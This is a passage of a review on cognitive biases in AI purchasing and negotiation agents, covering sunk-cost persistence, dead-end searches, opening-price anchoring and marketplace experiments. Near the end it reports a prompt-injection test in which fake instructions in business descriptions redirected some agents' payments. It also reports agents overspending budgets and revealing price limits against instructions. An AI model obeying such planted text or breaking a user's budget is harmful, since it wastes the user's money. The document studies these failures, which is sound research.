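Anchoring followed a different pattern. Bose scored it from 0, where the number in the question has no effect on the model's estimate, to 1, where the estimate equals that number. People score about 0.49. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B had a median score of 0 in every condition. On questions about invented quantities, the medians ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, and naming the experiment raised them only slightly. The anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been sensible. Bose didn't test questions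 for which a model has enough information to give a rough answer but not an exact one. Purchasing agents are often in this position. For example, an agent may have information about typical broadband prices but not about a fair price for a particular package.

### Staying with a goal that no longer pays

Models did persist strongly in a fishing game that researchers designed to study why people stick with bad goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted it for language models in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. A player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, but each net can hold only one kind of animal. Every turn brings a new offer of each animal. Switching to another kind empties the net, and the player starts again with the new offer.

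Suppose a net holds 20 animals and already contains 12 crabs. If crabs now come one at a time and fish come five at a time, finishing with crabs takes eight turns and starting again with fish takes four, so the player should give up the crabs. If crabs came four at a time, finishing would take two turns and the player should continue.

Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player scores 0, and a higher score means more persistence. They ran each model 40 times and compared it with people who had played the original game:

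| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too high to calculate | Fewer than people |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Two of the five models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, persisted more than people did. Claude abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were about as persistent as people. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, switched too readily. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it worse at judging when to switch.

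Persistence didn't always determine how well a model played. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, possibly because it chose the best alternative slightly less often when it switched (90 percent, compared with 95 percent for people). GPT-5 chose alternatives about as well as people, so its extra persistence is the likelier reason it filled about two fewer nets than they did.

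The extra persistence may not be a sunk-cost effect. In another game from the same work, players chose which potion to brew and learned its recipe by trial and error. Changing potions didn't erase anything they had learned, yet GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people. These models may repeat their choices whether or not they have anything to lose by switching. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 32B repeated potions just as often but was no more persistent than people in the fishing game.

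The researchers also used the potion game to test whether a long history causes repetition. They cut the history each model could read to as few as the last 12 of 188 turns, and the models' choices of potion barely changed. This counts against a long history being the cause. But a dozen recent turns may be enough to set a pattern, and the researchers didn't test a model with no history.

GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a website by itself, also played the potion game, using the same kind of online interface as the human players. It repeated its choice of potion 84 percent of the time and tended to retry the same recipe whether or not it had worked, whereas GPT-5 had mostly repeated recipes that succeeded. The difficulty of using the website may partly explain this repetition, since GPT-5.4 did much worse in the game than GPT-5 had done with text. A purchasing agent with GPT-5.4's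 habit might keep resubmitting a failed order or requesting a refund by a method the seller has already rejected.

The models that ignored past spending had an easier task. Bose told gpt-oss-120B that the project had poor prospects, and Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini financial results for both divisions. In the fishing game, the models had to notice from a series of changing offers that their goal was no longer worth pursuing. The experiments also used different models, so the type of task may not explain the different results. But purchases often resemble the fishing game, because a supplier that raises its price a little each year is unlikely to tell the agent to leave. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) also reports sunk-cost effects in agents that use tools, after searches that reach a dead end.

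## A search that has reached a dead end

An agent looking for a cheaper supplier can waste effort as well as money. It may run ten searches on a company that turns out not to deliver to the user's address, and then have to look elsewhere. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services tested how readily agents change direction. They gave ten models questions to research and varied what the agent's history contained at the start.

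The questions concern invented people and organisations, so a model can't answer them from memory. Each of the 1,000 "worlds" is a collection of 19 to 29 documents, most of them under twenty words long. In one world, the agent has to name the organisation that the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer: the curator came from a particular delegation; Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator; Hollman left to start an organisation in Harrowgate in 1951; and a founding record names it as Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents link the organising committee, through Ilsa Kalvane, to a company called Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

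The agent has one tool that searches by keyword and returns a title and short extract for up to three documents, and another that opens a document in full. In the dead-end test, which used 200 of the worlds, the agent could make twelve tool calls before it had to answer.

Before the agent's first call, Xiao and Yu filled its history with up to ten searches along the useless trail and the results the search tool would have returned. They then told the agent to continue where it had left off and answer the question. Other runs started with no history or with a neutral history of ten searches for irrelevant documents from the same world. The neutral history matched the dead-end history in layout and was within 5 percent of its length.

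### Separating failed work from a long history

An agent counts as having switched if at least one of its own searches returns a page where most documents belong to the productive trail. The main measure is the switch rate after a neutral history minus the switch rate after a dead-end history. The neutral history serves as a control because any long history might distract a model, whatever it contains.

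Alibaba's Qwen3-Next shows how the calculation works. It switched in 100 percent of worlds with no history, 87 percent after a neutral history and 23.5 percent after a dead-end history. Writing *p*₀, *p*ₙ and *p*_d for these three rates, the total drop splits into two parts:

*p*₀ − *p*_d = (*p*₀ − *p*ₙ) + (*p*ₙ − *p*_d)

76.5 = 13 + 63.5

So 13 points came from having a long history at all, and 63.5 came from what the dead-end history contained. No other model lost anything to length alone:

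| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
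| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

Xiao and Yu counted a difference as detected only if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero and it passed a significance test adjusted for the number of models. Every model except MiniMax M2.5 showed a difference that met this standard, although for GPT-5.6 Luna it was only seven worlds out of 197. The tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, is missing because its safety system blocks fabricated tool histories. Greater ability didn't make the Anthropic models less susceptible, since Opus 5 switched less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

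These results look different from those of Bose, who found no sunk-cost effect when the prompt stated that a project had poor prospects. In this experiment, nothing in the history marks the trail as a failure. The trail even leads to an organisation, which is the type of answer required, so an agent might take Meridian Analytics for the answer and stop. An agent that stops without searching counts as not switching, just like one that spends all twelve calls on the useless trail. The instruction to continue from where it left off may also have encouraged the agent to stay on the trail.

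The measure is lenient in other ways. A single productive search is enough, so an agent that wastes most of its calls before changing direction scores the same as one that changes at once. A purchasing agent's user might well care about that delay, for instance if a discount elsewhere expires during it.

It is also debatable whether the agent had any sunk costs. The planted searches didn't count against its budget, so it still had all twelve calls, and no money was involved. If past investment were causing the effect, one would expect the effect to grow with the investment. Xiao and Yu also tried histories of two and five dead-end steps, and Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two. That looks more like a model following the latest lead than one avoiding the waste of earlier work.

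In an exploratory version, the agents did the failed work themselves. The search tool favoured the dead end for an agent's first five searches and then worked normally. Qwen3-Next usually finished before running a normal search. It reached one in only 25 of 200 worlds, and switched away from the dead end in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached one in 199 worlds and switched in 85 percent of them, about the same rate as after a planted history. This version had no neutral comparison, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour the failed searches caused.

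### Does it matter whose work it was?

Many psychological explanations of commitment rely on self-consistency, the wish to act in line with one's own past choices. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists consistency and commitment among the processes behind that technique, along with self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. If something similar keeps an agent on a fruitless search, the agent should abandon the search more readily when someone else started it.

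Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the dead-end steps as notes, one line per step, and placing them before the question. In half of the runs, they introduced the notes as the agent's own work so far, and in the other half as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models switched. For eight models, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next had the largest gap. It switched 8 points less often when the notes were presented as a previous assistant's, the opposite of what self-consistency predicts.

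This favours the simpler explanation that the content of the history steers the agent, regardless of whose history it is. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found something similar on reasoning problems. When they showed 11 models failed attempts, performance fell by 10 to 20 percent and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The effect persisted even when a model had correctly identified the earlier attempt as wrong, which is hard to explain by a wish to defend past work.

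The ownership result doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect, because people also respond to other people's sunk costs. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports this effect in eight experiments with 6,076 participants, and it was no stronger when the other person was socially close. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted longer at a task after a partner had put effort into it. The ownership result is evidence only against the narrower idea that a model persists to justify itself.

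Other experiments did find that ownership matters. Kumaran and colleagues, whose model stuck to its first answer when it could see it, repeated the test after telling the model that the visible answer came from another model. The effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2 percent) as when it was hidden (31.3 percent). In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. The ratings followed the essays. The gap between the two groups was 4.2 standard deviations when the prompt let GPT-4o "choose" which essay to write and 3.2 when the prompt assigned one. The extra gap fits self-consistency, but most of the effect appeared without choice, and Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come simply from having a favourable or hostile text in the conversation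 history.

The age of the models may explain some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and then showed each one an answer it had not favoured. GPT-4o came to prefer that answer in 91 percent of trials when the prompt presented it as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, and in 17 percent when the prompt attributed it to another AI. Across the five newer models, the gap ranged from 5 points (GPT-5.4) to 27 points, always in the same direction. Xiao and Yu mostly tested recent models, so one would expect a small ownership effect, and it may be even smaller on questions of search strategy.

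Their test could also have missed an effect. Xiao and Yu report the difference in switch rates between the two wordings, but not the rates themselves. If nearly every agent switched with either set of notes, the test could not have shown an effect of ownership. A written label may also be a weak way to create ownership. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model it wrote something has little effect on how it judges the work, but that models are more lenient towards work they have just produced in the same conversation. A stronger test would have one agent carry out the failed searches, then give the identical record, in the same format, to an agent running on a different model.

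If a purchasing agent persisted because the earlier steps were its own, a developer could pass the task to a second agent and describe the history as someone else's. But if the content of the history is the cause, the second agent will persist too, and the developer has to remove some of the history instead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives some support for removing history. On a long task, Gemma 3 12B made fewer mistakes when it was shown only its most recent turns, which contained fewer of its past errors. However, this works only if later steps don't depend on steps from much earlier. An agent with no record that it had paid a refundable deposit, or that cancelling costs $25, would make worse decisions about whether to continue.

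### The first document on the page

Xiao and Yu used a separate set of worlds to test anchoring on the first piece of evidence, not on a first number such as an asking price. For example, the agent might have to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the two competing documents.

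Putting the misleading document first increased wrong answers by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). Xiao and Yu detected the effect in nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the order raised or lowered wrong answers. GLM-5's figure may be low because the model declined to choose between the candidates in 89 percent of trials. MiniMax M2.5 was the most easily misled by order but the only model that dead ends didn't hold back, so a model's resistance to one effect is a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

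The effect almost disappeared when the prompt supplied all five relevant documents in full, so that the agent didn't have to search. Order then made no detected difference on nine models and added 7.5 points to the error rate of Qwen3-Next. The two tasks also differ in how much evidence the agent sees, so this result doesn't establish that searching itself makes agents more prone to anchoring. An agent that searched had only three calls. If it used one to search and two to open the competing documents, it had read one document for each candidate and had little reason to prefer either. An agent given all five documents could see that three of them agreed.

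The models also failed in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the correct answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those trials, but it did in 43 percent of the others. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document but still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of the trials where it did. Requiring agents to read more before buying might therefore help Opus 5 but do little for MiniMax M2.5.

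Xiao and Yu tried instructions of this kind in a third test, where the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points for six of the nine models with usable results, and had no detected effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search for the suggested name, so it found documents supporting the correct answer in 20.5 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent when the user made no suggestion.

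Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points on GPT-5.6 Luna, 40 on GPT-5.6 Sol, 23 on Qwen3-Next and 30 on GLM-5. It lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened opposing documents more often. In all these tests, Xiao and Yu arranged the misleading material in a small archive in advance, and nobody gained when the agent believed it. A seller, in contrast, can profit from what an agent sees first and can respond when the agent starts looking elsewhere.

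## The opening price in a negotiation

An agent negotiating a purchase often learns the seller's price before anything else about the deal. The seller chooses this price and loses little by setting it high unless the buyer walks away. The opening price also matters in a series of agreements, because the price of one contract can become the starting point for the next.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform where two language models bargain by exchanging messages and proposals. In one game, the seller has an item that cost between 20 and 40 units of play money, and the buyer is willing to pay between 60 and 80. Neither knows the other's figure, and the seller always makes the first offer.

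In 100 games with GPT-4 as both buyer and seller, final prices followed opening prices closely. The rank correlation was 0.716, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by opening price also ranked them by final price. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference, making each new offer close to the midpoint of the last two. This sometimes led the buyer to offer more than the seller's opening price. It did so in 41 percent of games when it valued the item at about ten times what it had cost the seller, compared with 11 percent for an ordinary buyer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary to any negotiation.

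### What splitting the difference does to the price

Suppose the seller opens at *S*, the buyer replies with *B*, and every later offer is the midpoint of the two before it. If *S* is $2,550 and *B* is $1,530, the next offers are $2,040, $1,785 and $1,912.50, and the gap between consecutive offers halves each time.

To find where the offers end up, add half of any offer to the one after it. This sum stays the same throughout. If two offers in a row are *x* and *y*, the next is (*x* + *y*)/2, and

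(*x* + *y*)/2 + *y*/2 = *y* + *x*/2

The sum starts at *B* + *S*/2. Once the offers have settled on a price *P*, it equals *P* + *P*/2. Therefore 3*P*/2 = *B* + *S*/2, which gives

*P* = (*S* + 2*B*)/3

In the example, the price is $1,870. If the seller opens $300 higher, at $2,850, and the buyer still replies with $1,530, the price rises by $100 to $1,970. The buyer's reply has twice the weight of the seller's opening, so the buyer could cancel that increase by replying $150 lower.

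This calculation is illustrative and was not fitted to the data. GPT-4 only tended towards midpoints, and real negotiations end when somebody accepts, usually long before the offers converge. The calculation also assumes that the buyer's first reply stays the same when the seller opens higher. If the buyer replied higher too, it would end up paying more than a third of the increase in the opening price.

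### Sellers who open high on purpose

The dollar figures above are the two sides' target prices for an apartment in a larger experiment. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over 161 products from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. In one condition, they gave neither side advice about tactics. In another, they instructed the seller in the prompt to open above its target price. In a third, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

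A buyer scored 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid the most that the researchers assumed it would accept, which they set 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. They didn't give the agents this limit, so a negative score means a poor deal but not a broken instruction. The table shows average scores for two ordinary models and two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ. GPT-4o was the seller in the first two rows and Qwen2.5 in the last two:

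| Buyer | No advice | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The high opening price lowered GPT-4o's result by a little under 0.4 points, which would be about $270 on the apartment. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model less prone to anchoring. QwQ's results fit that conclusion, but o1 lost 0.40 points without a warning, about as much as GPT-4o. It still paid less than GPT-4o because it bargained better in every condition. Its loss was clearly smaller than GPT-4o's only with the warning, at 0.20 points compared with 0.32.

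The warning reduced losses for every buyer, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, which negotiated against copies of themselves. But no condition paired a warned buyer with an ordinary seller, so the warning may have made buyers haggle harder in general. Similarly, a seller told to open high may also hold out for longer, in which case part of the buyer's loss would not come from anchoring.

Afterwards, both agents answered a 16-question survey that psychologists developed for human negotiators. As buyers, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave slightly higher ratings when the seller had opened high, although they had paid more. GPT-4o's average rating of the process rose from 5.30 to 5.42 out of 7. In one pair of negotiations, it bought the apartment for $2,150 after an opening of $2,550, and for $2,450 after an opening of $2,750. It rated the process and the relationship with the seller higher in the more expensive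 deal. The researchers attribute this to the buyer counting the drop from a high opening as a success. A user who asks an agent whether it got a good deal may get an answer based on the discount rather than the price.

### Frontier models and the normalised price

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the 100-game NegotiationArena experiment with two leading models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing against a copy of itself. They converted every price *p* to a normalised price:

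(*p* − seller's value) / (buyer's value − seller's value)

A price's normalised value is its position on a scale from 0 at the seller's value to 1 at the buyer's value. The seller's value is what the item cost the seller, and the buyer's value is the most the buyer would pay. At 0 the buyer gets the whole gain from the trade, and at 1 the seller does. If an item cost the seller 30 and is worth 70 to the buyer, a price of 50 has a normalised value of 0.5.

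The researchers ran the games at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. More randomness might be expected to weaken the link between the opening and final prices, but the rank correlations rose:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

These figures look worse than GPT-4's, but the normalised scale can produce a correlation by itself. For example, suppose the seller opens at 50 and the buyer pays 45 in two different games. In the first, the seller's value is 20 and the buyer's is 60, so the normalised opening is 0.75 and the normalised final price is 0.625. In the second, the values are 40 and 80, so the same prices become 0.25 and 0.125. The normalised opening and final prices fall together, although the actual prices are the same.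 This could easily have happened in the experiment, because sellers' openings clustered at 50 and other multiples of five whatever the item had cost.

The final prices were also mostly close to the opening prices, which the scale doesn't explain. The buyers may have anchored on the opening prices, or they may have been generally willing to accept whatever was offered.

### Who names the first price

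Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, changed the opening directly. Their seller offered a camera at $550 or $520, and in a third version the buyer made the first offer. The buyers were three old Gemini models, and the table shows the average price each paid:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
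| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Opening $30 lower reduced the final price by $5.40 to $14.80. The midpoint formula gives $10. Because the product was the same each time, this is better evidence that the opening price affects the final price than a correlation across different items.

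Speaking first helped two of the buyers and hurt the third. The midpoint formula does not explain this mixed result. If the buyer opens and the seller replies, the weights swap and the price becomes (*B* + 2*S*)/3. For the apartment that is $2,210, so the buyer would do worse by going first. But the formula assumes that the seller names the same price whether opening or replying. If a low first offer pulled the seller's reply below $2,040, the buyer would gain from opening.

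Who makes the first proposal may matter less with newer models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models, including GPT-5.2. They varied who made the first proposal, how capable the models were, how strong the buyer's demand was, and how quickly delay reduced each side's gains. The last factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the four factors produced, and the other three together accounted for 10 percent. However, the prompts gave both sides the formulas for their payoffs, and an agent that can calculate what an offer is worth has less need to rely on the other side's proposal as a guide.

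A buyer who opens low can also keep some of that advantage after haggling. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares buyers using a method called TMI with buyers using ordinary reasoning. The TMI buyers made opening offers that were lower by 3.74 percent of the listing price. They conceded more, but still agreed on prices that were lower by 1.95 percent. TMI may have affected more than the opening offer, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sets the first offer directly.

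### Information or bias

An opening price can carry real information, so an agent that follows it isn't always making a mistake. Suppose a buyer thinks that a bicycle seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $300 or $400. Sellers with the $400 minimum open at $600 in 80 percent of cases and at $500 in the rest. Sellers with the $300 minimum open at $600 in 40 percent of cases and at $500 in the rest. After an opening of $600, the probability that the minimum is $400 is

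(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

After an opening of $500, the probability is 1/4. The buyer's best estimate of the seller's minimum is therefore about $367 after a $600 opening and $325 after a $500 opening. A buyer whose estimates differ by $42 is reasoning soundly, and only a larger difference would suggest bias. This calculation assumes that sellers don't exploit it. If every seller learns that $600 works better and opens there, the buyer can no longer infer anything about the minimum from the opening.

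Sellers' costs could also explain the correlations from NegotiationArena. A seller with a high cost has reason to open high and refuse low offers, so its final price would tend to be high even if the buyer ignored the opening. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by using one camera, but their buyers could still reasonably have inferred a higher cost from $550 than from $520.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by telling the model where the number came from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asks models to estimate a quantity after they see a number that is 1.5 times too high or too low. One prompt attributes the number to a random generator and the other to a reliable source. For each, the pull of the number is

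[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the true value is 600, the two numbers are 900 and 400. A model that answers 660 after the first and 540 after the second scores about 0.25, because its estimates differ by about a quarter as much as the numbers do. Any influence from a random number is bias, while a stronger influence from a reliable source shows that the model distinguishes between sources. None of these bargaining experiments included the equivalent test for a negotiation, which would be to tell the buyer that software had drawn the seller's opening price at random.

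Another approach is to give the agent the information it might be trying to infer. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a program whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. The harshness of the program's opening was partly random. In some runs, the agent was also told either the hidden traits themselves or their correct probabilities given the offers so far. If a high opening misleads an agent only by distorting its estimate of the seller's limit, an agent that knows the limit should not be misled. The opening could still reasonably affect how the agent bargains, because a seller that starts higher takes longer to come down. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated the best possible play against the program.

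Their main results concern overall bargaining performance rather than the effect of the opening price, but these results weaken the defence that agents follow prices because they learn from them. No leading model's estimates of the hidden traits became more accurate over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap between its results and the best possible play, compared with 18 percent for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. However, most of the error in the estimates concerned the program's stance, so the models may have judged its price limit somewhat better than these figures suggest.

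An agent's confidence matters under either explanation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence follow anchors even when their own answers are accurate, while confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong. Bose's results fit this pattern, since gpt-oss-120B ignored the number on general-knowledge questions but adopted it when estimating invented quantities. An agent that doesn't know what a broadband package should cost has good reason to learn from the seller's price, but the seller can also easily use that price to mislead it.

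### Remedies

Researchers have tried several remedies on newer models, but mostly measured whether the agent got better deals, not whether the opening price influenced it less.

The simplest safeguard is a reservation price, the most the buyer will pay, which the user sets before seeing the seller's offer. All 13 of Zhang and colleagues' agents had such a limit. When no price could suit both sides, 12 agents never agreed to a deal and the other agreed to one in 0.17 percent of cases. When such a price existed, the agents captured between 19 percent (GPT-4o-mini) and 69 percent (Opus 4.6) of the available gain. So a limit can stop the worst purchases, but an agent can still pay much more than necessary without exceeding it. Because every agent had a limit, the experiment doesn't measure how much the limit helped.

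An agent may also reveal its price limit. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on several small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. A buyer that reveals the most it will pay gives the seller no reason to accept less.

A stricter remedy is to take the choice of price away from the model. Oh and colleagues tested a fixed schedule in which the buyer's offers rise steadily from 50 to 100 percent of its budget, regardless of the seller's opening price or later prices. With six newer models as buyers of a single product, the average deal rate was 36.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent when the models chose their own offers, because sellers often left before the schedule reached a price they would accept. The schedule still produced the best overall scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so its value depends on the model and on how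 much a missed purchase matters to the user.

In the method Oh and colleagues prefer, the agent estimates the seller's cost and scores possible deals before it makes an offer. This kept the deal rate at 96.6 percent and raised the average score from 1.58 to 1.75 out of a possible 3. But part of that score is the discount from the seller's opening price, so a higher opening price can raise the score without saving the buyer any money. If the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer pays $450 for a camera, the discount component is 0.67 when the seller opened at $550 and 0.58 when it opened at $520. The researchers set the weight of each component from the choices of 180 people, who may themselves like a large discount. An agent meant to save its user money would do better to leave the discount component out.

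Training can teach a buyer to use its own opening offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a negotiation by a buyer trained with rewards for good results. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer opened low, conceded in small steps and paid $30, a normalised price of 0.21. This is a single example, and a buyer that negotiates this way might lose deals with less patient sellers.

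Letting a model think for longer looks less promising than Takenami and colleagues' results suggested. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models management scenarios that tested six biases. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and it did not shrink reliably as the models reasoned more. For some models, though, the amount of reasoning varied little. GPT-5.1 never averaged more than about 120 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, even when allowed 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios the result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The models also made single judgements, with no seller to argue back.

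An independent price gives the agent a starting point other than the seller's price. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their abstract goods with real Amazon products and showed agents the market price range, the seller's tone harmed results less for all 11 models they retested. The real products also changed the range of possible prices, so the market information may not explain all of the improvement. A direct test would vary the seller's opening price for the same product, with and without a market price.

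## Agents that buy and sell for people

Besides responding to an opening price, a purchasing agent has to keep to a budget, choose between sellers, and notice what a website adds to the order before it pays. Researchers have tested agents on whole transactions, some with real goods and money. Most of these tests end after a single purchase, so they can show that an agent made a bad deal, but not that one agreement led it into a larger one.

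### Buying within a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and had nine models haggle over 50 of them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer knew the retail price and its user's budget, and had instructions to pay as little as possible and to reject any deal above the budget. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, the budgets would be:

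| Budget | Amount | Smallest discount that keeps within it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 percent of retail | $32,394 | None |
| Retail | $26,995 | None |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | 10 percent |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | 20 percent |
| 80 percent of wholesale | $17,277 | 36 percent |

With the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so the negotiation should end without a deal, but buyers sometimes agreed to one anyway. Across all five budgets, buyers overspent in 0.36 percent of negotiations with GPT-4o mini, 6.25 percent with GPT-3.5 and 11.76 percent with Qwen2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model. The other six models ranged from 0.53 to 4.78 percent. No model went over either of the two largest budgets, which implies that Qwen2.5 7B overspent in nearly 20 percent of negotiations with the other three. Newer models seem to do better, since the 16 in *Preference Is Not Permission*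 (2026) almost never bought an item priced 20 percent above a stated limit.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the largest budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, buyers often overpaid after they revealed their budget and the seller moved its price towards that figure. The seller raised its demand during the conversation, but the buyer hadn't agreed to anything in between, so this is a single bad deal rather than an escalating commitment.

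Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the highest and lowest average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points apart. Zhu and colleagues call this early settlement, and think that buyers stop bargaining once the price is within budget. But part of the gap may come from the budgets themselves, because a buyer that keeps to a wholesale budget for the Camry can't accept a discount of less than 20 percent, however badly it bargains. Comparing the two largest budgets would be fairer, because neither forces a discount.

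### Taking the first offer

Buyers can protect themselves by comparing offers from several sellers, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents rarely did this. The study, conducted at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid for one.

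Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. Agents accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues say that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in their lowest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the rates were 60 percent and 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold difference. They conclude that speed would matter more than quality in such a market, but that depends on whether the proposals differed. The businesses in a companion test of search rankings were identical, and if the businesses in this test were too, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first proposal.

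Another result suggests that the habit can leave customers worse off. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total value customers received, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the extra businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

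The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, and fake instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 4B, were much more vulnerable. Fake instructions often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary persuasion also increased the payments it received.

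The experiment can't show escalation, because these agents read the manipulative text in a business description rather than in a series of growing requests, and the transaction ended when they paid. But a preference for the first proposal could help a seller begin an escalating commitment, since an agent would probably accept a small offer sent quickly.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

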